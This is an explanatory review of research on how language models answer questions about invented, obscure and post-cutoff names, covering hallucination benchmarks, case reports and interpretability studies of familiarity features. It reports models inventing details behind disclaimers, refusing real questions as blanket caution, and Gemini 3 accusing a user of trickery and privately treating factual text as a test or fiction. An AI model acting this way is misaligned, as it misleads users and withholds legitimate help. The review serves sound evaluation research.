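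The difference within MixedEntities is larger still. GPT-4o accepted 22% of the invented medicines and 91% of the invented bacteria. Claude 3 Haiku, a small commercial model, accepted 28% and 97%. This may be partly because the words in a scientific name carry real information. *Lusitanica*, for example, means "Portuguese", and the first word of a species name is its genus. When asked about the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model placed it in the genus *Koponeniella*, which only restates the name, called it a flowering plant native to Mexico, and added that this was all it could confidently provide.

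Location also mattered, with models most likely to accept made-up businesses and events in moderately well-known cities and countries. Bang and colleagues suggest that a model has enough knowledge of famous places to detect that something is missing, and can detect that it has little knowledge of obscure ones. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

Mistral Nemo accepted 91% of recombined names and 76% of brainstormed ones, so some models describe most invented names, however they were made.

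### Abstentions that still contain false claims

A reply can doubt that a name is real and still mislead the user. PhantomBench examined 64 of the replies that counted as abstentions and found that 23 (36%) also made specific claims about something related. It checked these claims on the web and found that 11 of the 64 replies (17%) included at least one that was false or concerned something else that doesn't exist. Because the sample is small, the true share of such replies could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%.

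One invented event was the "Delta Air train crash". When asked where it happened, Qwen 3 8B replied that there didn't appear to be any well-documented event of that name. It then described a train derailment near the airport in Atlanta that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. A user who trusts the disclaimer has more reason to trust the description, because the disclaimer suggests that the model flags missing information.

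The published hallucination rates count such replies as successes, so they understate how often a question about an invented name leads to false information. If the 17% rate held for all abstentions, a model that abstained on 90% of invented names would still give false information in those abstentions for about 15% of all the names, more than the 10% on which it failed to abstain. The sample mixes several models and kinds of question, so this only roughly indicates how large the problem could be.

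### When abstention is only general caution

A model that refused every question would score perfectly on invented names, so a high abstention rate means little until the same model has also answered questions about real things.

The Gemma 2 models are an extreme example of this. In HalluLens, they accepted at least 70% of the invented animals, plants and bacteria but none of the invented medicines, because they refuse to give information about any medicine, real or not.

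HalluLens also includes 5,000 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, which lets a reader compare the two habits in the same model.

| Model | Accepts recombined names | Accepts brainstormed names | Refuses questions about real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48.1% | 11.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1% | 10.4% | 63.6% |
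| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 90.9% | 76.1% | 1.1% |

Across all 13 models, those that refused more real questions tended to accept fewer invented names on average (correlation about −0.70). Much of the apparent skill at spotting invented names is therefore a general tendency to refuse. Some refusals of real questions were sensible, since the Wikipedia questions included obscure topics. When Llama 3.1 8B did answer, it was wrong 48% of the time.

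General caution only partly explains how often a model accepts invented names. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o accepted invented names about equally often overall, but Claude 3 Haiku refused 64% of the real questions and GPT-4o only 4%. Qwen 2.5 14B accepted fewer invented names than either of them and still answered most of the real questions.

In PhantomBench, too, the models that abstained most often on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more than other models on common real ones. Still, most of the models abstained much more on invented names than on common ones, so their abstentions depended to some degree on the name.

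UnknownBench handles this more directly by subtracting one refusal rate from the other. GPT-4 refused 65.1% of its unanswerable questions and 12.1% of its answerable ones, a difference of 53 points. For the 7-billion-parameter base model of Llama 2, the difference was 0.3 points. These rates combine questions about invented names with questions that have other kinds of false premise, such as why human blood is colourless.

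### Invented names compared with rare ones

Invented names are easier to tell from famous names than from obscure ones, and PhantomBench tests both comparisons. Its common real names have at least 500 matches in Dolma, and its rare ones have no more than 15. It measured how often eight models abstained on each group, separately for terms and entities and for each of the four kinds of question, which gave 64 combinations.

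Across these combinations, the abstention rate on invented names correlated more closely with the rate on rare names (0.755) than with the rate on common ones (0.322). When a model often abstained on invented names for one kind of question, it usually abstained often on rare names too.

This supports the researchers' claim that invented names can stand in for rare ones when testing whether a model will bluff. Testing with invented names is less work because any answer is wrong, whereas with rare names someone has to find out the correct answers.

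The correlation does not show that models can't tell invented and rare names apart, because it measures whether two rates rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. Suppose a model abstains on 90%, 70% and 50% of invented names for three kinds of question, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of rare names. The correlation is 1, even though the model's abstention rate is 30 points higher on invented names for every kind of question. The correlation would also be 1 if the rates for rare names were the same as those for invented names.

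Testing whether models distinguish invented names from rare ones would require comparing the abstention rates for the two groups, or measuring how often some score correctly ranks a pair of one invented and one rare name. Even equal abstention rates would not settle the question, because "There is no such festival" and "I don't know that festival" both count as abstention.

The researchers sorted the abstentions by type. A reply could express uncertainty, suggest that the name was a typing error, ask for context, guess from the parts of the name, or decline the question while assuming that the thing exists. Most models used these types in similar proportions for invented and rare names. With common names, they more often assumed that the thing existed and objected only to the question, for instance by replying that a concept has no particular date. This is better evidence that models treat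 invented and rare names alike than the correlation is. But the uncertainty category includes both replies that admit ignorance and replies that say the model can't confirm the thing exists, so it could hide the difference that matters most to a user.

Responding similarly to rare and invented names would not always be a fault. A model has probably learned almost nothing about a name with 15 mentions or fewer in 2.3 trillion tokens, so "I don't know it" is the right reply, as it is for an invented name. It would be a mistake to deny that the rare thing exists. PhantomBench doesn't report how often models did that.

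### What is known about newer models

The PhantomBench results, although from 2026, cover no models newer than Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS, and current models are far more capable. Developers' own reports add little about newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no false-premise test in its section on honesty and hallucinations, although Anthropic included one for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of this kind, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the false premise about 77% of the time. False premises can also be about real things, such as the colour of blood, so this is not a rate for invented names.

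A newer model doesn't necessarily abstain more often, at least on questions about real facts. When answering factual questions from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Better knowledge should help a model notice that a museum in a famous city is invented. It's less clear that it would help with an invented bookshop in Hong Kong, since no model has a complete list of the bookshops there.

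### Are the invented names really invented?

PhantomBench treats a name as nonexistent if it doesn't appear in Dolma, a collection of text that goes up to 2023. The researchers acknowledge that some of the names could therefore belong to real things that are too obscure or too recent to appear there.

Joining words at random keeps this risk fairly low, because few of the combinations will match a real name. "Vibrator third palatalization" would almost certainly be unused even if nobody had searched for it. In GPTKB 2.0, most of the entities missing from Wikidata turned out to be real, but a language model had generated those for a list of real things. The risk is greater for invented entities such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", because people name real ones the same way the program does, and someone could easily start a festival with that name.

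If Gemini 2.5 Pro could recognize some of the supposedly invented terms as real, it should have accepted them when asked whether they existed. It accepted only 2.8% of the terms, or about 30 out of 1,060, so at most about 30 could be real terms that it recognized. The limit for entities is much looser, because the model accepted 29%, or about 350 out of 1,200. Most of those are probably hallucinations, but a few could be correct answers that the test marked as wrong. A web search for the 350 names would show how many.

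Real names mislabelled as invented are unlikely to explain the gap between existence and meaning questions. The researchers used the same names for both, and a model that knew a real festival would both confirm that it existed and describe it, so such names would raise both rates by about the same amount.

How much a mislabelled name matters also depends on the model. OLMo-7B, one of the eight models in the comparison with rare names, was trained on Dolma itself. Even if a name in the test turns out to be real, it was absent from OLMo's main training text, so any details OLMo gives are unsupported. For a model with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, like Claude Fable 5.1, the training data could include the name in two and a half more years of text, and the test would then count a correct description as a hallucination.

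Some of the patterns for entities also contain numbers, which the program replaces with random ones. A four-digit number can be anything from 1000 to 2299. If the program picks each digit evenly, about 46% of names with such a number would have a year after 2023. An election dated 2187 is obviously invented, but one dated 2025 could coincide with a real election held after Dolma's text ends.

The web search in GeneratedEntities covers recent names better because it searches the web on the day of the test, though it can still miss a small shop without a website. PhantomBench recommends web searches for smaller sets of names, and anyone can rerun its program against a newer collection of text. Rerunning it would also help once the current names have spread online, since later models could learn from their training text that these names come from a test.

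Liu and colleagues defend invented names for a different reason, arguing that they simulate the new concepts a model will meet after its training ends. Invented names can stand in for new ones when testing whether a model makes things up, since it has learned nothing about either, but not when testing whether it gives the right reply. It is correct to say that there is no country called Eprurg, but a test that rewards this answer would also reward the habit of denying that real but recent things exist.

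## What do models do with people, things and events that appeared after their training?

Some models nearly always admit that they don't know about recent events, and others nearly always answer anyway. When a model answers wrongly, it usually denies that something happened or exists, makes up details about it, or answers as if nothing had changed since its training. It is hard to predict which of these errors a user will get, partly because a model's knowledge doesn't stop at a single date.

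### Why a cutoff is a blur

People keep writing about a month's events long after the month ends. Reviews, court cases and encyclopedia articles can take years to appear, so a model trained soon after an event has only the first reports to learn from.

*Entity Cloze By Date* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an early dataset of entities sorted by date, gives an idea of the delay. The researchers collected things with a date of origin in Wikidata and an English Wikipedia article of at least 500 words on 1 September 2021. They found 599 from 2017, 427 from 2019, 363 from 2020 and 158 from the first eight months of 2021. The numbers were already falling before the pandemic cancelled some events in 2020. Onoe and colleagues attributed the decline to editors not having added newer entities yet.

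The dataset leaves out people because a birth year doesn't show when someone became prominent. A politician born in 1970 can be a recent name for a model trained in 2024.

The sources in a training set also end at different times. LLaMA, an early Meta model, was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 but on web crawls that ended in 2020. A product launched in 2021 could therefore appear in its Wikipedia text but not in its crawled web pages.

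Even a new web crawl contains a lot of old text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured how much this matters by collecting monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They then looked for the month whose versions each model predicted best, and called it the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

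perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Lower values mean that the text is closer to what the model learned.

Three models trained on a collection called the Pile best matched Wikipedia from March 2020, the date of the collection's copy. The Pile included that copy three times. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in its training data were versions from before 2023, most of them from web crawls. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs often miss pages that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's developers excluded all of wikipedia.org, but the model still matched Wikipedia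 from around January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles.

These tests used pages that had existed since 2016, so they show which version of a familiar subject a model has learned best. RedPajama may still have learned about things that first appeared in 2022. They could be in its 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the rest of its training data would mention them rarely. A name from the last year or two before the cutoff is therefore likely to be obscure to the model, even if it is well known by the time a user asks.

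Training after the main run also makes a model's knowledge cutoff less sharp. Developers often continue training on newer text, or on example conversations that people wrote more recently. The model can learn scattered facts this way about a period it otherwise knows little about.

### Measuring where knowledge ends

The method in *Dated Data* needs access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench*, which needs only a model's answers. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to extract about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, around seven for each week, whose answers nobody could have reliably predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. On average, about ten news outlets had covered each story, so obscurity is less likely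 to explain why a model doesn't know it than it would be for local news.

The prompt instructed models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 also gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it matched the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

The researchers put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find sudden changes in the average. It divides the series into segments and, in a common version of the method, minimises

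Σ (score − average of its segment)² + β × (number of change points)

where β is a penalty that stops the algorithm from finding a change at every small fluctuation. Suppose a model averages 1.5 points on 100 questions and 0.1 on the next 100. Treating all 200 as one segment gives an average of 0.8, which is 0.7 away from each group's own average. A change point between the groups therefore reduces the first sum by 200 × 0.7², or 98, and the algorithm adds it if β is smaller than that.

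The table compares the change points for seven models with the cutoffs their developers published and the cutoffs the models gave when asked. The last column shows how often each model refused or evaded questions about events after its last change point.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Change points | Refusals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
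| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

Five of the seven models gave a cutoff earlier than their last change point. GPT-OSS gave September 2021, which was off by two years. That was the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, so GPT-OSS may have learned the date from text about its predecessors.

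Several models have two change points, with only partial coverage of the period in between. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024 and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model had its main training on data up to early 2023 and then a more limited update.

That may be true of some models, but for at least eleven models from nine developers, the first drop came on 19 or 26 February 2023. It seems unlikely that nine companies all stopped collecting data in the same fortnight. Thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff wouldn't explain the shared dates either, since the drop would then come at a different date for each model. The questions may have become harder, or the companies may have relied on the same web data. The later change points vary much more and are better evidence of where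 each model's knowledge ends.

### How often models admit that they don't know

Refusal rates after the last change point ranged from 13% to 99%, even though every model had the same instruction to admit ignorance. The rates could well be lower in ordinary conversation without that instruction.

A low refusal rate matters because most of the remaining answers weren't right. Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.14 points out of 2 after its change point, so at most 7% of its answers can have earned full marks. It refused 13% of the questions, so at least 80% of its replies were wrong or incomplete attempts. The same calculation gives a minimum of 58% for GPT-OSS 120B and only about 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.

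Further training can change how often a model refuses questions about events after its cutoff. Mistral Small 3.2 refused nearly every question about 2025 and got all 15 it attempted wrong. A PLLuM model, which other developers made by training Mistral Small further, got full marks on 20 of the 252 questions about events after its cutoff, partial marks on about 27, and zero on the remaining 81%. It scored higher because it answered more often, and Pęzik and colleagues attribute its occasional high scores to guesses and marking errors. Some questions are easy to guess, such as which of two players won a tennis match.

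A refusal doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Developers can train a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, and it may then refuse even when it has learned the answer, so the researchers tracked refusals separately from scores.

### Denial, invention and outdated answers

*LLMLagBench* doesn't count the three kinds of wrong answer separately, but it contains examples that help to tell them apart.

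When a model makes up details about something recent, it can draw on the name itself, as it does with invented names. Onoe and colleagues hid short phrases in sentences about various entities and measured how well three language models predicted them. In one sentence, the hidden phrase was the DNA inside the cell, which mRNA vaccines do not "affect or reprogram". The models were worse at predicting phrases about things from 2020 and 2021, which were mostly new to them, than phrases about things from 2017 to 2019. When the researchers replaced the new names with "the entity", the predictions became even worse. T5's perplexity, for example, rose from 19.4 to 26.7.

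Names such as Hurricane Ida probably helped the models guess, although the researchers caution that part of the increase could come from "the entity" making a sentence read oddly. The models could use information about new things when they had it. Adding one sentence that defined the new entity lowered T5's perplexity to 13.6, better than its 15.4 for older entities without a definition.

Outdated answers are harder to notice because the question may not mention anything new. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model relied on older, higher American limits and gave no sign that they might be out of date. A check for unfamiliar names would not have caught this error,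 because the question contained none.

Denial and outdated answers can overlap. The boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. If a user asks when he died and the model replies that he is still alive, the answer is outdated and also denies his death. The reply is reasonable given what the model learned, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that an automatic grader might accept it.

This suggests that new things and new facts about old things tend to cause different errors. Nothing in the training text contradicts the name "copper horse armor", so the easy mistake is to make up a number. When a head of state has just lost power, thousands of training documents describe the person as in office, and denying the loss of power is consistent with all of them.

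### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In the test mentioned in the first section, *Wired* asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro. It asked them a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time on 3 January 2026, hours after the capture. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the magazine's account. *Wired* used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also asked Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers.

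After its denial, ChatGPT wrote that Maduro was still in power and that the user had probably mixed up real events with exaggerated accounts of them. It listed sensational headlines, misinformation on social media and confusion between sanctions and military action as possible reasons.

Perplexity stated flatly that no such invasion had taken place. It also said, correctly, that Maduro was president "as of late 2025". It would have been reasonable to give only that fact and say that it had no later information.

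In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus reports that Claude and Gemini got the event right. All four companies' models had finished training before it happened, so a training cutoff doesn't force a model to deny later events.

The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a cutoff of September 2024. When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use less computing power on the answer. The surprising claim that made a search necessary may also have made the question look suspicious.

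Asking four chatbots one question each can't show how often they deny real events. The following month, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,100 questions based on the same day's BBC reporting. These products can search, so the test measures how well they find and use news as much as what the underlying model does without searching.

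### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

ChatGPT and Perplexity had only the user's question to work from. In a November 2025 case, a user supplied evidence and the model dismissed it.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. Karpathy showed it news articles, pictures and search results. Gemini replied that they were fake, called real Wikipedia entries AI-generated, and pointed to small details in the images as proof. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. Once the tool was on, the model found the date and apologised.

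Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the exchange took place a day before the model's release on 18 November. Karpathy thought the model he used might have been an earlier version with outdated instructions, so the released model may have behaved differently.

In the forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes using the released version of Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. According to the lightly summarised reasoning that Google showed, the newsletter had to be fiction set in 2025, partly because the date in the model's instructions was in the future and partly because GPT-5 was not a real model. According to the reasoning in another conversation, Gemini 3 itself did not exist.

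Nothing in the edits Blair received showed that the model had treated a factual text as a story, so a user who couldn't see its reasoning couldn't have known. The harm was small in this case, but a model asked to check the newsletter's facts could have made errors that were hard to trace.

Search didn't entirely solve the problem. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro, with search on, who led the US Department of War. The model gave the right name, but the reasoning before its answer included the possibility that the news pages it found were satire or came from an alternate reality.

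People use a model only after its training has ended, often a year or more later, so it should expect the current date to be after its cutoff in every conversation. A model without tools can't check whether a photograph or an article has been forged, but it should need much less evidence to accept a date after its cutoff than to accept that somebody has forged an encyclopedia.

### Why deny something instead of admitting ignorance?

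ChatGPT didn't have the news about Maduro because it answered without a web search. That doesn't explain why it denied the news, since it could have replied that it had no information from after September 2024.

Marcus argues that language models learn which words go together and lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise. That could account for all three kinds of wrong answer, so it doesn't explain why a model would deny an event rather than make up details about it. Blair suggests, more specifically, that Google may have trained Gemini 3 so heavily on tests that the model tends to treat anything unusual, such as a strange date or an unknown product, as part of another test.

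The training text may also encourage denial. A startling claim that contradicts well-known facts often opens an article that debunks it. ChatGPT's reply about Maduro reads like such an article and even lists reasons why people might be confused. Later training could strengthen the pattern if developers reward models for rejecting false premises. The people who reported these cases did not test either explanation.

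*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. In its experiment, language models rated true and false claims about recent events from 1 (not believable) to 7. Before some of the ratings, the models received a briefing on persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear. The briefing lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating for true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and left its average for false ones at 4.38. Adding a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false raised the average for true claims to 5.40 and lowered it for false ones to 3.44.

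A warning about misinformation can make a model doubt accurate news without making it any better at spotting false news. The effect may depend on the model, since GPT-4o-mini's ratings for true claims rose slightly after the same warning. Giving a claim a lower rating is also weaker than denying that the event happened.

### Asking a model which events it doesn't know

For this experiment, Guo and colleagues needed events that were new to GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ended in October 2023. They checked whether events were new to the model in two stages, both of which relied on the model's self-reports.

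In the first stage, the researchers asked the model about 20 events. For each one, it had to give the year, state whether it had reliable knowledge of the event and whether the event came after its cutoff, list any specific facts, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. It classified eight events as after its cutoff, listed no facts about them and rated its confidence at 1. It reported reliable knowledge of the other twelve, with a confidence of 4, and the researchers excluded them.

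Some of the eight are clear cases, such as the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024 and Iran's missile attack on Israel that April. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, is not a clear case because, according to the paper's list of true claims, the Heritage Foundation set it up in 2022, more than a year before the model's training data ended. The model still reported this obscure name as a recent one. Most people heard of the plan later, so the model may have learned too little about it, and the "2025" in its name could also have suggested a later date.

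Other items on the list were too general to have a date. "Murder, Homicide, and Violent-Crime Cases" was one of the eight, although the model's training data must have covered many murders. "California & LA Wildfires" was among the twelve that it reported knowing, presumably because of earlier fires, but a model can recognise a type of event without having any information about the latest example.

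The second stage used 800 false claims that another model had written about the eight events. GPT-4o-mini judged each claim and reported the basis for its judgement. It labelled 398 judgements as having no reliable basis, 370 as based on general knowledge, 31 as based on recognising a familiar conspiracy theory, and one as based on recalling a specific fact. General knowledge can be enough to reject a claim about an unknown event, such as the claim that the 2024 World Economic Forum implanted microchips in people.

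The researchers repeated the second stage with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 240 false claims from the main experiment. It reported no basis for 105 of them, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 108, although its published cutoff of January 2025 is later than the events of 2024. Guo and colleagues point out that nobody had ever circulated these claims, so a model could have information about an event and still have no basis for judging an invented detail about it. However, *LLMLagBench* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores dropped in March and June 2024, so some of the events may also have been missing from its training data. Even so, "no basis" can indicate an invented detail as easily as a recent event.

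Reports like these are still useful for choosing test questions. If a model can't give a single fact about an event when asked directly, it is unlikely to use such facts in the experiment that follows. GPT-4o-mini also rated the true claims 4.03 on average, almost exactly the middle of the scale, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that didn't know the events.

We can't tell from the reports why the facts are missing. The model may have learned them and failed to recall them, or its later training may have taught it to decline to answer. It also needs the right cutoff date to judge reliably whether an event came after it. If GPT-OSS took September 2021 as the end of its training, it would call everything from 2022 recent, including events it can answer questions about.

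A stronger check would take the dates from outside sources and score the model's answers to specific questions, as *LLMLagBench* does. It would also include invented events among the real ones. All 20 events in the first stage were real, so we can't tell from the eight judgements whether GPT-4o-mini would have given the same response to an invented bridge collapse.

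## What happens inside a model when it meets a name?

In the models whose internal activity researchers have examined, an unfamiliar name produces a measurable signal before the model starts its reply. The best-studied signal appears for invented, recent and obscure names alike, so it shows that a name is unfamiliar but not why. It is also only weakly linked to the reply, so a model can register a name as unfamiliar and still describe the person or thing it supposedly refers to.

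### How researchers look inside

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, each list has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 *layers*. Each layer computes new numbers and adds them to the old ones. This running total is the *residual stream*, and the numbers inside the model at any point are its *activations*. After the last layer, the model uses the total at the final token to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token.

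Two kinds of component do the adding. *Attention heads* copy information from one token's position to another, and *MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons) process each position separately.

A list of 2,304 numbers can also be treated as an arrow in a space with 2,304 dimensions, and a property such as familiarity may correspond to a *direction* in that space. The *cosine* measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

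A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read a property from the activations. A typical one computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at some token and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, such as real and invented names, then test the probe on other examples. A probe that works shows that the information is present, but the model itself may make no use of it.

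The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Suppose a probe scores three invented names 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real names 0.5 and 0.2. The invented name scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Probes need labels, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* looks for meaningful directions without them. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list of activations x from a large dictionary of directions:

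x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Its training keeps nearly all the strengths a₁, a₂ and so on at zero for any one token. Each entry in the dictionary is called a *latent*, or *feature*. Researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it.

To test whether a direction d can affect behaviour, they add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

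This is *steering*, and α sets its strength.

### From tokens to facts

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced how Gemma 2 processes names by running it on two similar prompts, the first about a known entity and the second about an unknown one. They copied activations from one part of the model in the first run into the second run and measured how much this restored the first run's answer. If the effect was strong, that part carried information the answer depended on.

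In the early layers, attention heads combine information from the parts of a name at its last token, since neither "Kawhi" nor "Leonard" alone identifies the basketball player. Signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones become clearer until about layer 9, then level off. Later attention heads move facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. For Kawhi Leonard, one head in layer 18 promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", and one in layer 20 promoted "NBA" and "basketball".

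### Features for known and unknown names

To find the familiarity signals, Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete statements about them, such as one naming a film's director. They labelled an entity *known* if the model got at least two facts right and *unknown* if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. A model can guess a film's genre without knowing the film, so some labels will be wrong.

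All the unknown entities were real, so most of their names were obscure to the model. Other researchers have used the same method with made-up people in the unknown group. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses "Jaime Vasquez". A feature for "unknown" names can therefore come from obscure real names or from made-up ones.

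For every latent, Ferrando and colleagues calculated a separation score:

s = f_unknown − f_known

Here f_unknown is the share of unknown entities that activate the latent at the last token of the name, and f_known is the share of known entities that do. A latent active on 70% of unknown songs and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 for songs. To find latents that worked for any kind of entity, the researchers compared each latent's lowest score across the four kinds. They reversed the sign of the score and did the same to find a latent for known names, and excluded latents active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens.

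The best "unknown" latent in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent player, and on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". It was also active on "Michael Joordan", which is only a misspelling. The best "known" latent was active on the real versions, such as "12 Angry Men".

Predictability explains little of these latents' activity. The words of a famous title are easier to predict than those of an obscure one, so the latents could simply be responding to surprising text. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text in three models and found that no latent's activity had a correlation above 0.07 with the probability the model had assigned to the token.

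### What steering changes

The researchers found the latents in the base model, then used them to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline nearly every question. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. In one example, the model declined to describe Wilson Brown without steering, but described him when the "known" direction was added. Removing the "unknown" direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream made refusals much rarer.

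The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B, and the "known" direction didn't reduce refusals at all in Llama 3.1 8B.

More steering didn't always produce more caution either. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin, Germany" when asked for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a real basketball player unknown to the model. At a strength of 400, it replied that it couldn't find any information about such a player. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player.

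The "unknown" direction also interfered with fact retrieval. The attention heads that retrieve attributes normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name's last token reduced that attention even when the name was famous, while adding the "known" direction increased it. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the top "unknown" latent reduced attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-best latent did so in nine.

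Recognition had less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew each entity, and it favored "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering the model with the "unknown" direction made "Yes" less likely for known names. So the model's answer about whether it knows a name can contradict its internal signal.

### The songs from after the cutoff

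Ferrando and colleagues also ran the models on 283 titles of songs from after August 2024, the date they took as the models' knowledge cutoff. The table shows how many of these titles activated each latent.

| Latent | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 76% | 53% | 55% |
| "Known" | 13.4% | 6% | 22% |

The researchers used the songs to check whether their latents tracked knowledge, and the result suggests they did. It also shows that the "unknown" latent can't identify why a name is unknown. The latent responds to a song that didn't exist during training, a real player whom the training text barely covered, a made-up title and a misspelled famous name. A program that read only this latent would have no basis for choosing between "that may be too recent for me" and "there is no such song".

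At least 41% of the new songs activated neither the "known" nor the "unknown" latent in Gemma 2 2B, so an inactive "unknown" latent isn't evidence of familiarity. Song titles are a difficult test because many are ordinary phrases or repeat the titles of older songs, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been in the training data.

The result doesn't rule out that activations differ elsewhere in the model depending on whether a name is nonexistent, too recent or obscure. To find such a difference, researchers would have to compare all three kinds of name directly, as *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) and other studies with Polish models do.

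### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, and worked out how some of them connect. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the MLPs, and traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They then changed those features in the real model to see whether its output changed as predicted. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

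When the researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "pickleball". When they asked it in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it had no definitive record of such a person.

In the chat, features for sports pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to the chat format activated this group, so the model appears to start every conversation with a push towards declining. "Unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, added to that push.

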